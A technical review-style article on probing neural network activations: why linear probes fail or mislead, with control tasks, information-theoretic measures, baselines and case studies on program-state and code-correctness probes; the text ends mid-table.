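The fair comparison is between a probe on the activation and a second probe trained on the output scores. The experimenters tried this on Pythia-1.4B, an open language model, with a simpler task. The prompt lists six pairs of words, adds distracting text and then asks for the partner of one word. On 193 trials that the fully trained model got wrong, the probe on the final activation was right 14.0% of the time and the probe on the scores 18.1%. Guessing among the six listed partners would give 16.7%. Neither probe had learned much from 20 training examples per class, so either could still have an advantage over the other.

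Probes do worse on values that a program computes than on values stated in the prompt. The previous section's result on real Python code, where probes did no better than guessing among values already in the prompt, fits this pattern, as do two other tests in the same study. The first test used texts that describe the contents of several boxes and then changes to them. Probes read the original contents with 54% to 87% accuracy and the current contents with 0% to 29%. The second used CRUXEval-O, a benchmark in which models predict the output of Python functions. At the position of the answer, probes read the function's input at 12.7 to 16.0 times chance and its output at only 2.7 to 5.1 times chance. The experimenters had planned for at least 40 wrong answers per model but got between 7 and 12, too few to establish that probes can recover information missing from the model's answer.

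Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, had more success with computed values. They gave language models short Python programs whose answer is a single digit, and fitted a probe at every layer on the last token of the prompt. They also moved the same activation into a prompt that contained the question but not the code, to see whether the model's remaining layers could produce the answer from it. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe could read the answer an average of 10.7 layers before the moved activation was enough for the model to produce it, a gap of about 38% of the network's depth. Across 16 models, the average gap ranged from 24% to 42%.

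Chen and colleagues' way of measuring this gap tends to lengthen it. The gap runs from the first layer where the probe is right to the first layer where both methods are right, so it can't be negative. With about 28 layers and only ten possible digits, a probe has many chances to be right early by luck. They report that their main findings hold when they require two or three consecutive correct layers. This makes lucky guesses less likely but doesn't rule them out, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and their probes can be right or wrong together.

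### Probes go out of date

A probe can also fail because the network changed after the probe was fitted. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* follows a 7-billion-parameter version of the open language model Olmo 3 through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The accuracy of a probe fitted before this training and left unchanged fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. When a new probe was fitted at each checkpoint, accuracy fell only to 79.2%.

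Refitting therefore removes just over half of the old probe's loss. The rest could mean that the variable became harder to read linearly, but the experiment doesn't show whether the network lost information or arranged it differently. The probes read word pairs listed in the prompt, not Python variables, although the problem doesn't seem specific to word pairs. To follow a program counter through training, it is better to fit a new probe at each checkpoint as well as keeping the old one.

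### When the network succeeds and the probe fails

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) reports a different kind of failure. Each program consists of 16 assignments, some of them irrelevant, and a final query. For example, if a program contains the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q and then asks for z, the network has to follow the chain back to 8. Chains in the training data have up to four steps. The transformer has 12 layers, activations of 512 numbers and 37.8 million parameters, and it answered more than 99.9% of new programs correctly.

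Wu and colleagues expected the network to update a complete table of variables after each line. They fitted linear probes to the activations at the newline token ending each line to predict which digit, if any, each of the 26 letters held. At the best layer, the probes predicted the correct value for 30.87% of assigned variables and the complete table for 8.90% of lines.

The paper gives no chance level for these numbers. Guessing one of ten digits would give about 10%, but better guesses are possible. Partway through training, the network reached 56% accuracy mainly by answering with a number from the first or second line, because long chains often start there. A probe could use a similar shortcut, so 30.87% isn't necessarily a partial success. The result for complete tables is also weak. Only one variable has a value after the first line, and first lines make up 1 in 16 of the lines probed.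 A probe that got the table right after every first line and wrong after every other line would score 6.25%.

The network answers accurately, so the information must be somewhere in it. Wu and colleagues located it by patching, which means copying activations from one run into another to see whether the answer changes. They used pairs of programs that differed in the digit at the start of the chain. In most programs, the digit moved through the tokens to the right of the equals signs, from 8 in the first line to b in the second and q in the third. This happened mainly in layers 6 to 9. The digit then moved to the queried variable and finally to the colon after it. When the answer was on the first line, the network often used a shortcut and moved the digit to the final colon almost immediately.

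Linear methods worked at these tokens. Wu and colleagues used linear classifiers to select 10 components of the activation that predicted the digit and 26 that predicted the variable's name. Swapping only those components between programs changed the output as intended in 92.17% of cases for digits and 87.08% for names. The original probes were applied to the wrong tokens, and the table they were meant to find may never exist at any single token.

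The query comes last, and information in this network flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations on an assignment line can't depend on which variable the query names. This means the explanation Wu and colleagues suggest, that the network tracks only the assignments it needs for the answer, can't be complete. It seems more likely that each line holds its own entry and the table is split across the program. Probes at the right-hand tokens could test this by comparing variables the query depends on with variables it doesn't.

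### Two failed logins or a locked account?

In a 2026 login-protocol test, a probe did well overall but missed one important distinction. The experimenter ran about 4,000 simulated sessions through Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. In the protocol, three failed login attempts lock the account, logging out resets the count, and writing is allowed only after logging in. Breaking any rule puts the session permanently in a "rule broken" state. The other five states are logged in, locked, and logged out with zero, one or two failures. The transcript contains no state labels, and the third failed attempt produces the same error message as the first two.

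A linear probe read the correct state 88.6% of the time, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common state and 76.9% for a classifier that saw only the text. The most informative cases were those in which the same events in a different order could have led to a different state. The probe scored 80.8% on these cases, where no method that ignores order can exceed 60.4%, so the activations contain more than an unordered list of events.

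But the probe couldn't distinguish two failures from a locked account. In the order-dependent cases, with only these two states to choose from, it was right 50.8% of the time, and no layer did meaningfully better than chance. In a second set of transcripts, which stated the rules at the beginning, the probe's accuracy reached only 56%.

Its accuracy depended on how many turns had passed since the last failed attempt. It correctly identified the two-failure state 82% of the time immediately after a failed attempt, 34% after two to four uneventful turns, and 10% after five to eight. Most of the errors were predictions of "locked". For accounts that were locked, accuracy rose from 59% to 96%.

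The experimenter took this as a sign that the model becomes more certain of a lockout over time. The probe's training data may offer a simpler explanation. A locked account stays locked, while an account with two failures leaves that state at the next login attempt, so long gaps may be more common in locked sessions. If the probe can't detect the count, it could use the gap instead. Training the probe on data where both states have the same distribution of gaps would test this.

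To test whether the model had stored a wrong count, the experimenter trained two more probes on separate halves of the sessions. If it had, both probes should have read the same wrong state. They agreed on only 34% of the cases that the original probe got wrong, which suggests that the probes were guessing. The original probe had made these errors with 79% to 93% confidence, so a probe's high confidence here doesn't show that its reading is correct.

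The low agreement is hard to reconcile with such a consistent bias towards "locked" in the errors, since two probes with the same bias should often make the same mistake. Training each probe on half the data may also have made them less reliable. Their agreement on cases the original probe got right would be a useful comparison.

The test used only linear probes on single tokens, so it doesn't support the experimenter's conclusion that the model doesn't store the count at all. The three failures might still be readable at their own tokens. The model never had to act on the state, so it might count them only when a later question requires it. Asking the model whether another login attempt is allowed would show whether it can make the distinction, but the experimenter didn't run a behavioural test.

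### The same board with different labels

Sometimes a probe fails only because its labels describe the variable in the wrong way. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They probed for whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes had an error rate of 20.4%, compared with 1.7% for probes with one hidden layer.

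The linear probes' error rate of 20.4% was not much better than guessing at colour. Averaged over a game, nearly half the squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong about a quarter of the time. The network therefore appeared to store the board nonlinearly.

Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* found that the labels were the problem. The network predicts moves for both players, and it represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Linear probes trained only on black's turns or only on white's turns were almost perfect. A probe trained on one player's turns also worked reasonably well on the other's once Nanda reversed its answers.

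The arithmetic explains why the original labels didn't work. Let m be +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. With black as +1 and white as −1, the colour of a disc is

colour = t × m

Colour is the same as m on black's turns and the opposite of m on white's turns. If the turns are equally common and m doesn't depend on whose turn it is, the correlation between m and colour over all turns is zero. A linear probe can add t and m but can't multiply them to get colour. Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probes read both and multiplied them.

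A similar problem could arise in a SUBLEQ transformer, which has to choose between the next instruction and a jump target. Suppose an activation holds both addresses and a flag for the branch decision. The next program counter then depends on a product of the flag with the addresses, so a linear probe for it could fail even if linear probes can read the flag and both addresses perfectly. A probe trained on the labels "jump" and "continue" would find the branch decision even when a probe trained on counter values (0, 3, 6 and so on) misses it.

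### Diagnosing a failed probe

A low score can have at least six different causes, and each calls for a different check.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little training data | Add examples and compare training and test scores | The test score keeps rising and is far below the training score |
| Wrong label format | Refit with relative labels, bits or classes | One format works where another fails |
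| Variable held at another position | Probe other tokens and layers separately | A linear probe succeeds elsewhere |
| Variable split across tokens | Fit one probe to several tokens together | The joint probe succeeds where single-token probes fail |
| Nonlinear encoding | Compare linear and nonlinear probes, with controls | Only the nonlinear probe succeeds, and it beats its controls |
| Variable absent | Run the other checks and test the network on a task that needs the variable | All probes fail and so does the network |

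Checking the amount of training data first makes sense because it requires no new theory about the network. If a linear probe does badly even on a large training set, more examples are unlikely to help. Wu and colleagues' probes used 512 numbers to choose among 11 options for each of 26 letters, which takes 146,718 parameters per layer. A separate probe for one variable at one type of token would need far fewer parameters.

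Different label formats need to describe the same variable at the same token, or the effects of format and position can't be told apart. Splitting the data is often a quick way to find a hidden dependence. Nanda's probes worked once black's and white's turns were split into separate sets. With a SUBLEQ network, the equivalent would be to fit separate probes for steps that jump and steps that continue, or for each current value of the program counter.

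A probe that reads several tokens together may be using information that was already in the input. For example, a joint probe on the tokens for mem[a] and mem[b] can do the subtraction itself. The experimenter should therefore fit the same joint probe to the activations before the first layer. Only an improvement over that baseline suggests that the network has added something.

A nonlinear probe can find what a linear one misses. In a small text classifier built as an interpretability puzzle, linear probes could read seven of eight yes-or-no properties from 64 activations. For the eighth, whether the text mentioned a country, a linear probe scored 0.487 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, while a nonlinear probe scored 0.987. The classifier stored this property along the same direction as whether the text mentioned food. The sign of the value along that direction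 showed whether the text mentioned food, and its distance from zero showed whether the text mentioned a country. Texts with a country had values near zero, and texts without one had values far from zero on either side. The square of this value alone scored 0.976.

That example is unusually clear because a single square was enough. With a larger nonlinear probe, it is harder to rule out that the probe computed the variable itself. Jin and Rinard changed the rules of the program, which is a stricter control than random labels because the new labels still follow from the commands. The new rules should be about as hard to execute as the old ones.

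Of the possible reasons a probe fails, the variable's absence is the hardest to establish. The input determines every later state, so absence can only mean that the network hasn't computed the variable at the places and layers the researcher examined. If the network reliably solves a task that requires the variable, as in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, a failed probe is a reason to look elsewhere. Absence becomes the best explanation if the network fails that task and larger probes on several tokens also fail.

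## When is high probe accuracy misleading?

A probe can reach 98% accuracy on held-out examples by using a memorised list of labels, or by reading another property that correlates with the variable.

### Probes that memorise

A probe can reach high accuracy by memorising the label for each input. For example, "table" is almost always a noun, so if the activation identifies the word, a part-of-speech probe can simply learn to map that word to "noun". Testing on held-out sentences doesn't reveal this, because they mostly contain the same words as the training sentences.

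In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced a test for whether a probe's high accuracy is misleading. They gave each distinct word a random label, the same one at every occurrence. Nothing about the language predicts these labels, so a probe can only get them right by memorising them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, its selectivity is only 5 points, and the 95% is weak evidence that the network encodes the property being probed.

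Belinkov reports that linear probes tended to have high selectivity in these experiments, while nonlinear probes could have high accuracy but low selectivity. In a few studies, simple and complex probes ranked representations in the same order, but ranking them by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse that order.

The random labels have to stay fixed for each word. If every occurrence got a new label, there would be nothing to memorise, and any probe would score at chance on held-out examples. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a paper on detecting test questions in a model's training data, recommends using labels that change with each occurrence to check the whole procedure for bugs. If a probe beats chance on those labels, there is a leak somewhere, usually in how the researcher rescaled or split the data.

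Control tasks are less informative for program state. In the SUBLEQ network, a control task for the program counter would assign a random label to each counter value. If there are eight values, each with its own embedding, a linear probe on the counter's token can predict both the real and the random labels perfectly, so its selectivity would be 0 even though the counter is present. Low selectivity means memorisation could explain the probe's score, but the variable may still be there.

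The branch decision has the opposite problem. It depends on two operands, which form 65,536 possible pairs. A linear probe with 257 parameters can't memorise a random label for each pair, so its selectivity would be high, but it could still compute the real labels by subtracting one operand from the other. Jin and Rinard's changed commands are a better control for this, because random labels only detect memorisation. Belinkov similarly finds it unclear how to apply control tasks beyond single words, for instance to properties of whole sentences.

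Another remedy is to split the data so that the probe can't succeed by memorizing labels. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) kept the words that carried the answer from appearing in both the training and the test set. With SUBLEQ, a researcher could fit a probe for whether a number is odd or even on 200 of the 256 memory values and test it on the other 56. If the network had given each value an unrelated embedding, the probe would score about 50% on the test values.

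### Amount of information and ease of extraction

A powerful enough probe can compute a variable from the input by itself, so it may score as well on a random network as on a trained one. The mutual information I(z; h), which measures how much knowing the activations h reduces uncertainty about the variable z, has the same limitation. If no two inputs produce the same activations, I(z; h) equals the information the input carries about z, whatever the network's weights are.

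Pimentel and colleagues, who recommend complex probes for estimating this quantity, therefore measure a difference instead. They apply a control function c to the activation, for example one that keeps only the identity of the word, and calculate

gain = I(z; h) − I(z; c(h))

They considered this a better criterion than control tasks, but according to Belinkov, later work found the two almost equivalent in theory and in experiments.

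Mutual information still leaves out how easy a variable is to extract. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, found a way to measure that. Imagine that two people both have the activations, but only one has the labels and has to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The first t₁ labels go out uncompressed, at log₂ K bits each for K possible values. Both people then train the same probe on those labels. The sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on to the last label. The total is

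code length = t₁ log₂ K − Σₙ log₂ p(yₙ | hₙ)

where the sum runs over all the later labels, and p is the probability that the latest probe gave to the correct one.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels and the first 100 take 100 bits to send. If the probe then gives every correct label a probability of 0.95, the other 900 take 0.074 bits each, and the whole message takes 167 bits. With a variable that is harder to extract, the probe might give the correct label a probability of 0.5 for the next 100 labels, 0.8 for the 300 after that, and 0.95 only for the last 500. This message takes 334 bits, twice as many, although the final probes are equally good.

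There is some evidence that networks are more likely to use properties that are easy to extract. Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues, in which models were more likely to make predictions consistent with a property if it was easy to extract, as measured by code length. This is only a correlation. Code length also depends on the probe and the dataset, so a comparison between two layers is fair only if both use the same probe, examples and block sizes.

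### More dimensions than data

With enough weights, a linear probe can fit labels that mean nothing. Consider N activations with d coordinates each, in general position, so that no flat boundary passes through more than d of them. Thomas Cover's theorem from 1965 gives the share of all two-way labellings that a flat boundary can separate without a mistake:

share = (1/2)ᴺ⁻¹ × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

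C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N − 1. The formula is therefore the probability of getting at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When N = 2(d + 1), there are 2d + 1 tosses, and getting at most d heads is as likely as getting more than d, so the share is one half.

For activations with 768 coordinates, a common size in smaller language models, a linear probe can perfectly fit half of all random labellings of 1,538 examples. This share drops sharply from 99.99% at 1,400 examples to about 0.004% at 1,700. Even well above 1,538 examples, training accuracy isn't trustworthy, because a probe that can't fit all the random labels in a set can still fit far more than half of them.

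Scoring on held-out activations reveals such a probe only if those activations are not also in the training set. Before the first layer, the activation vector at one memory cell's token takes only 256 different values, however many examples the researcher collects, so a randomly drawn test set would contain the same vectors as the training set.

Regularisation makes meaningless fits less likely. The penalty in ridge or logistic regression discourages large weights. Small weights are enough to read a variable that moves the activation a long way, but fitting random labels usually takes large ones, because the activations with different labels differ only in small, accidental ways.

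*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) describes an extreme case. The probe had to predict whether Qwen3-4B, a small language model, would write correct code for a programming task, using only the activation at the last token of the prompt. With 444 tasks and 2,560 coordinates, a flat boundary could have fitted any labels. Di Cicco first reduced the activations to the directions that held 95% of their variance. That alone may not be enough, because with 355 training tasks, a probe on about 177 directions would still have a 50% chance of fitting random labels perfectly. Di Cicco therefore also penalized the weights of the logistic regression.

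The researcher then has to choose the strength of the penalty and the layer. Picking whichever scores best on the test set would make the test score too optimistic. Di Cicco avoided this with nested cross-validation:

1. Set aside 20% of the tasks at random.
2. Divide the rest into five parts, and score each of the 40 combinations of layer and penalty on every part after fitting it on the other four.
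3. Refit the best combination on all of that 80%.
4. Score it once on the tasks set aside in step 1.

Di Cicco repeated this for 50 random splits. Layer 30 with the strongest penalty tested performed best most often, in 16 of the splits, so an even stronger penalty might have worked better.

To find out whether a score could be luck, Braun uses a permutation test. It shuffles the labels, refits the probe, records the score and repeats this many times. With B shuffles, the p-value is

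p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (1 + B)

Refitting the probe after each shuffle of the labels matters because some of the chance variation in accuracy comes from the fit. In simulations with nothing to find and a threshold of 5%, the permutation test gave a false alarm in 2% to 2.5% of runs, while resampling the items without refitting the probe gave one in up to 8.7%. With ridge regression, refitting takes very little computation because the held-out predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the list of labels, so each shuffle needs only one more multiplication.

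Comparing two probes can take far more data than showing that one beats chance. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, suggest running a small pilot first, then choosing enough training examples that a fitted probe is guaranteed to fall short of the best possible one by less than half the difference seen in the pilot. The bound on this shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many. If the pilot shows a difference of only about 0.5 points, there may be no real difference to detect.

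### What the input and an untrained network already provide

Even with plenty of data, a probe may read information that does not come from the network's training. Three comparisons help identify its source.

| Fit the same probe to | What is missing there | What a higher score on the real network suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The input, or the activations before the first layer | All computation by the layers | The layers made the variable easier to read |
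| The same network with random weights | Everything learned in training | Training made the variable easier to read |
| A network trained on shuffled data | The order of the training data | The network learned from that order, not just from which tokens are common |

The copying baseline for SUBLEQ memory is an example of the first comparison. Belinkov reports that several studies made the second comparison and found that probes can read a lot of information even from random features.

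No single baseline can show that a network computes the variable a probe reads. In a 2026 experiment, small transformers learned to continue routes through London, Manhattan and Boston, and a nonlinear probe predicted from their activations which part of the city the route had reached. Its accuracy was 51 to 55 points higher than on an untrained network, while training on data with all tokens shuffled raised accuracy by only 1 point. These results don't establish that the network keeps track of its position, because it had probably learned which places are near each other and stored that with each place's token. When the experimenter copied activations from one route into another, almost four fifths of the effect on the output was already present at the embeddings, before the first layer. Neither baseline could have revealed this, because neither network has the embeddings learned from the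 real routes.

An untrained network can also do more than pass its input along. Let a and b be +1 for an odd operand and −1 for an even one, and suppose an activation holds both. A linear probe on a and b can't tell whether exactly one of them is odd. Now add a single unit from an untrained MLP, with random weights u and v:

f = ReLU(ua + vb)

If neither weight is 0, some weighted sum of a, b and f gives the right answer in all four cases. For example, with u = v = 1, the sum a + b − 2f is 0 if exactly one operand is odd and −2 otherwise.

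This affects the test proposed earlier for the SUBLEQ network, in which a linear probe for the lowest bit of mem[b] − mem[a] can exceed 75% accuracy only if some layer has combined the operands. A random layer can do this by chance. The effect would be much weaker than in the small example because each operand has 256 possible values, but the probe should still have to beat the same probe on an untrained copy of the network.

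A baseline is fair only if it is as easy to fit as the real probe. Braun simulated 96-dimensional activations for two sets of texts that differed on the surface but not in whether a model had seen them, and used a second probe, trained only on surface features, as the baseline. As Braun raised the number of surface features from 96 to 1,200, the baseline's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 57.0%, because the same number of examples had to determine many more weights. Subtracting this weaker baseline made the activations look more informative than they were, and the rate of false alarms rose from 3% to 99%.

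The baseline is also an estimate. In one of Braun's tests on a real model, the p-value was 0.0075 when the calculation treated the baseline as exact and 0.0745 when it accounted for the baseline's uncertainty.

### Properties the task doesn't need

Training can make a property readable from a network's activations even when that property doesn't help with the task. Ravichander and colleagues showed this with an artificial task where they controlled which properties were useful. Each example was a pair of strings made of the letters a and b, and the network had to predict whether both began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c somewhere after the first letter in some of the strings. They trained a recurrent network that turned each string into one vector, then fitted a nonlinear probe to those vectors to detect the c.

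| Where c appeared in the training data | Could c help with the task? | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| In half of the strings, at random | No | 90.3% |
| In first strings that began with a | Not by itself | 93.6% |
| In all strings that began with a | Partly | 91.1% |
| In both strings whenever they began with the same letter | Completely | 100% |

Always giving the more common answer would score 50.2%. The network got every example of its own task right in all four versions, so its performance doesn't show which version it had learned from. The probe's accuracy doesn't separate the first three versions well either.

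Spare capacity seems to be part of the reason probes can read variables that a network doesn't need for its task. When Ravichander and colleagues made the network's vectors smaller, probe accuracy fell but task accuracy stayed the same. Making the probe larger didn't reliably raise its accuracy.

They also tried to make the network discard information about the c by penalizing it during training whenever a second classifier detected the c. When the c was random, this classifier ended up with 39% to 49% accuracy, no better than guessing. But new probes trained afterwards reached 94.5% to 100%, so the network still encoded the c in a form the second classifier couldn't detect.

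The same thing happened with real text. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One version of the training data contained about 70,000 sentence pairs, all in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with any decision. A probe for tense scored 82.8% on a network trained this way and 82.9% on one trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Much of this accuracy came from word embeddings pretrained on other text. When the networks learned their embeddings from scratch, the scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. Some present-tense sentences probably remained in the past-tense data, because the automatic rules for identifying tense agreed with the reference labels only 89% of the time.

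An untrained network might also preserve properties it doesn't need, since random layers pass on much of their input. The experimenter behind the city routes tested this with a transformer trained to continue paths through small mazes. The next step depends on the current cell and the goal, so the experimenter predicted before training that, late in the path, probe accuracy for the starting cell would be at most 10 percentage points higher than in an untrained network. Accuracy was 20% in the trained network and 5% in the untrained one. This could be because attention copies input tokens forward whether or not a later layer needs them. But in an 8-by-8 maze the current cell is a clue to the starting cell, so the trained network may score higher simply because it represents the current cell more clearly.

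A control version of the SUBLEQ network would be easy to build by training it only on programs where the jump address c always points to the next instruction. Jumping and continuing would then lead to the same instruction, so the branch decision would not affect the next counter. If a probe on the counter's token could read the branch decision as well in this network as in the normal one, the probe's accuracy would not be evidence that the normal network uses the decision to choose the next instruction.

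### Reading something that goes along with the variable

A probe can be accurate without reading the variable if another property predicts it. Braun describes probes for detecting whether a text was in a language model's training data. One had an AUC of 0.698 on a collection in which the training texts were older than the others. (The AUC is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) On texts from a single dataset without that difference in age, the same method reached only 0.540 and 0.519. The training texts in that dataset had appeared in training just once or twice, which may also have made them harder to detect. But other researchers have separated training texts from other texts in collections split by date using only topic and style, without the model.

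Di Cicco's probe for correct code had an AUC of 0.881, while a classifier using only prompt length reached 0.657. Length might help because harder tasks take longer to describe. To remove the effect of length, Di Cicco fitted a straight line for each of the 2,560 coordinates, predicting its value from prompt length, and subtracted the prediction. The probe still scored 0.842 on the remainder.

This procedure removes only linear traces of length, but that is unlikely to matter here. Three nonlinear models that used only prompt length scored between 0.642 and 0.657, so length alone probably can't account for 0.842. Di Cicco gives the main result a margin of ±0.008, which covers only the variation between random splits of the same 444 tasks. For a new sample of tasks, a standard formula gives a margin of about ±0.035, which still leaves the result clearly above the length-only scores.

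Problem difficulty is a more serious alternative explanation for the probe's accuracy. The tasks came in easy, medium and hard versions, and the paper has no baseline that uses difficulty. Suppose half of all problems are easy, with 90% of programs correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct. A probe that detects only whether a problem is easy would predict correctness with an AUC of 0.90. But it would give two programs for the same problem the same score, even if only one was correct.

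*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) measured how much of the signal in correctness probes comes from the problem. Two language models wrote up to ten different programs for each problem, and probes were used to predict whether each program was correct. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, a probe given only the problem scored 0.891, and one given both the problem and the program scored 0.886. The second probe scored only 0.553 among programs for the same problem, so it was mostly detecting which problems the model can solve.

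The activations of gpt-oss-20b, by contrast, did contain information about the program itself. The score rose from 0.720 without the program to 0.851 with it, and the probe scored 0.772 among programs for the same problem.

Campos and colleagues then fitted probes on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested them on programs in another. The network stayed the same, unlike in the tests where probes went out of date during training. The test problems were always new to the probe.

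| Signal | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| Model's own confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.696 | 0.691 |

The confidence score is the probability the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether the program is correct. It needs no training, and its performance barely dropped. On gpt-oss, the probe lost its entire advantage over the confidence score. The probe's score among programs for the same problem also fell, from 0.772 to 0.609, so even the part of the signal that problem difficulty can't explain was partly specific to the language.

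Probes that predicted whether the model's own verdict was right were even more fragile. Those trained on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, scored 0.699 and 0.829 on that dataset but 0.480 and 0.478 on BigCodeBench, whose tasks mostly call software libraries. A gpt-oss probe trained on BigCodeBench itself reached only 0.507, so the change of data isn't the only reason for the low scores.

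Campos and colleagues also tried limiting the probe to six directions that they had found to control the verdict. On Qwen3-Coder, this raised the probe's score from 0.668 to 0.728 when the language changed. Random sets of six directions scored 0.48 to 0.61, so the gain didn't come from having fewer dimensions. On gpt-oss, the restricted probe scored slightly below the ordinary one.

*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar et al., 2026) compared 576 combinations of model, method and data. Each was used to find a direction that separates correct from incorrect programs, then to pick the correct program out of four candidates, where guessing succeeds 25% of the time. No combination of methods was best everywhere. On BigCodeBench, the best combination succeeded 71% to 77% of the time across four models when the direction came from other BigCodeBench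 tasks. When the direction came from tasks that a language model had made up, the same combination succeeded only 16% to 28% of the time.

A change of data doesn't always lower performance so much. For Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval, a set of short self-contained problems, one method succeeded 74.5% of the time with a direction from other HumanEval tasks and 79.1% with one from MBPP+. MBPP+ also consists of short Python problems, which may be why its direction still worked.

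Ribeiro and colleagues suspected that their directions mixed correctness with style, because correct and incorrect programs often also differ in structure and variable names. So they built pairs that isolate the bug, mostly by changing one thing in a correct program, such as a plus to a minus. On BigCodeBench, a direction fitted to such pairs accurately separated other pairs of the same kind, but it didn't carry over to choosing among the benchmark's own candidate programs. One possible reason is that an artificial edit leaves traces that a model's own mistakes don't, such as an unlikely symbol in an otherwise ordinary line.

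## What does it mean for a variable to be spread across many dimensions?

"Spread across many dimensions" can mean that a variable lies along one direction that mixes many coordinates, that the network stores several copies of it, that it needs several directions at once, or that many variables share a smaller number of dimensions. A linear probe can succeed in all four cases.

### One direction, many coordinates

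Let y be +1 or −1, and suppose an activation has 100 coordinates, each equal to 0.1y plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variable lies along a single direction, the one with 0.1 in every entry. A probe given one coordinate predicts y correctly 58% of the time. A probe given all 100 is correct 98% of the time, because averaging the coordinates reduces the noise.

If we choose new axes so that this direction becomes the first one, the same activation has y plus noise in the first coordinate and pure noise in the other 99. The first coordinate alone then gives 98% accuracy. The activation contains the same information as before, but the variable now looks concentrated in one coordinate instead of distributed across many.

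Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, found a mixed direction of this kind in an LSTM, a network that updates one running state at each token. The LSTM had 20 units and learned to output as many tokens as it had received. The activity of two units visibly tracked the count, but copying both units' values from one run into another made the network follow the new count only 39.9% of the time. Copying the value along one learned direction instead worked 82.6% of the time. Grant and colleagues trained that direction to make such swaps succeed, which gave it an advantage, but its success still suggests that the count involved more than those two units.

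### Why coordinates have no special status in principle

A little algebra shows why rotating the residual stream doesn't have to change what the network does. Let R be a rotation matrix, so that RᵀR = I. Replace the stream h by Rh, every matrix W that reads from it by WRᵀ, and every matrix V that writes to it by RV. Each layer then receives

(WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh,

which is exactly what it received before. The rescaling operation inside each layer could interfere, but not if it only divides the activation by its overall size. Elhage and colleagues trained a language model with that kind of rescaling and then applied random rotations to it. The effect on its loss was tiny.

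Nothing in principle makes a network align a variable with a single coordinate. If a variable lies along a random direction in a residual stream with 1,280 coordinates, each coordinate typically holds about 1/√1280, or 3%, of its size.

Trained transformers' preferred coordinates take extreme values. In a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates with values above 6 or below −6, far outside the usual range. They also computed the kurtosis of each activation's entries, which is the average fourth power of their deviations from the mean, divided by the square of their variance. Activations that point in random directions should have a kurtosis of 3. The real activations had a much higher kurtosis, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

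Earlier experiments ruled out the rescaling operation and rounding errors as causes, so the researchers suspected Adam. Caples and Neuhaus tested this in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training the same 12-million-parameter model twice on simple children's stories. With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the expected 3. With stochastic gradient descent, whose updates don't depend on the choice of axes, it stayed at about 3, though training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This tests the cause directly, but only on one small model.

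A coordinate can be large without being informative. For example, a probe can't learn anything from a coordinate that stays near 50 on every input, even if the other coordinates are much smaller. The number of coordinates a variable occupies also depends on the choice of axes, and repeating the measurement after a random rotation shows how much.

### Several copies

An activation with three noiseless copies of y is

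h = (y, y, y).

A probe can read the variable from any one of the three coordinates, so deleting the other two does no harm. Ridge regression gives all three the same weight, as it would in the earlier example with 100 noisy coordinates, so you can't tell copies from a mixture by looking at the weights. Fitting a separate probe to each coordinate is a better test, because these probes reach 100% accuracy here and only 58% in the mixture.

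These three copies also lie along a single direction, the one with equal entries, so projecting out that direction removes all of them. Whether the variable counts as redundant therefore depends on whether the researcher removes coordinates or directions. A network can also keep copies at different tokens, and changing the activation at one token leaves the copies at other tokens intact.

### Ten digits on a circle

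Some variables need more than one direction. Place the digits k = 0 to 9 evenly around a circle:

h = (cos(2πk/10), sin(2πk/10))

A linear probe with ten classes separates all ten digits. If its weight vector for class j is the point for digit j, then the score for class j on digit k is cos(2π(k − j)/10). This score is 1 for the correct class and at most 0.81 for any other.

A linear regression on the digit's value does much worse. The best fit is

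prediction = 4.5 − cos(2πk/10) − 3.08 sin(2πk/10)

and its R-squared is only 0.63.

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
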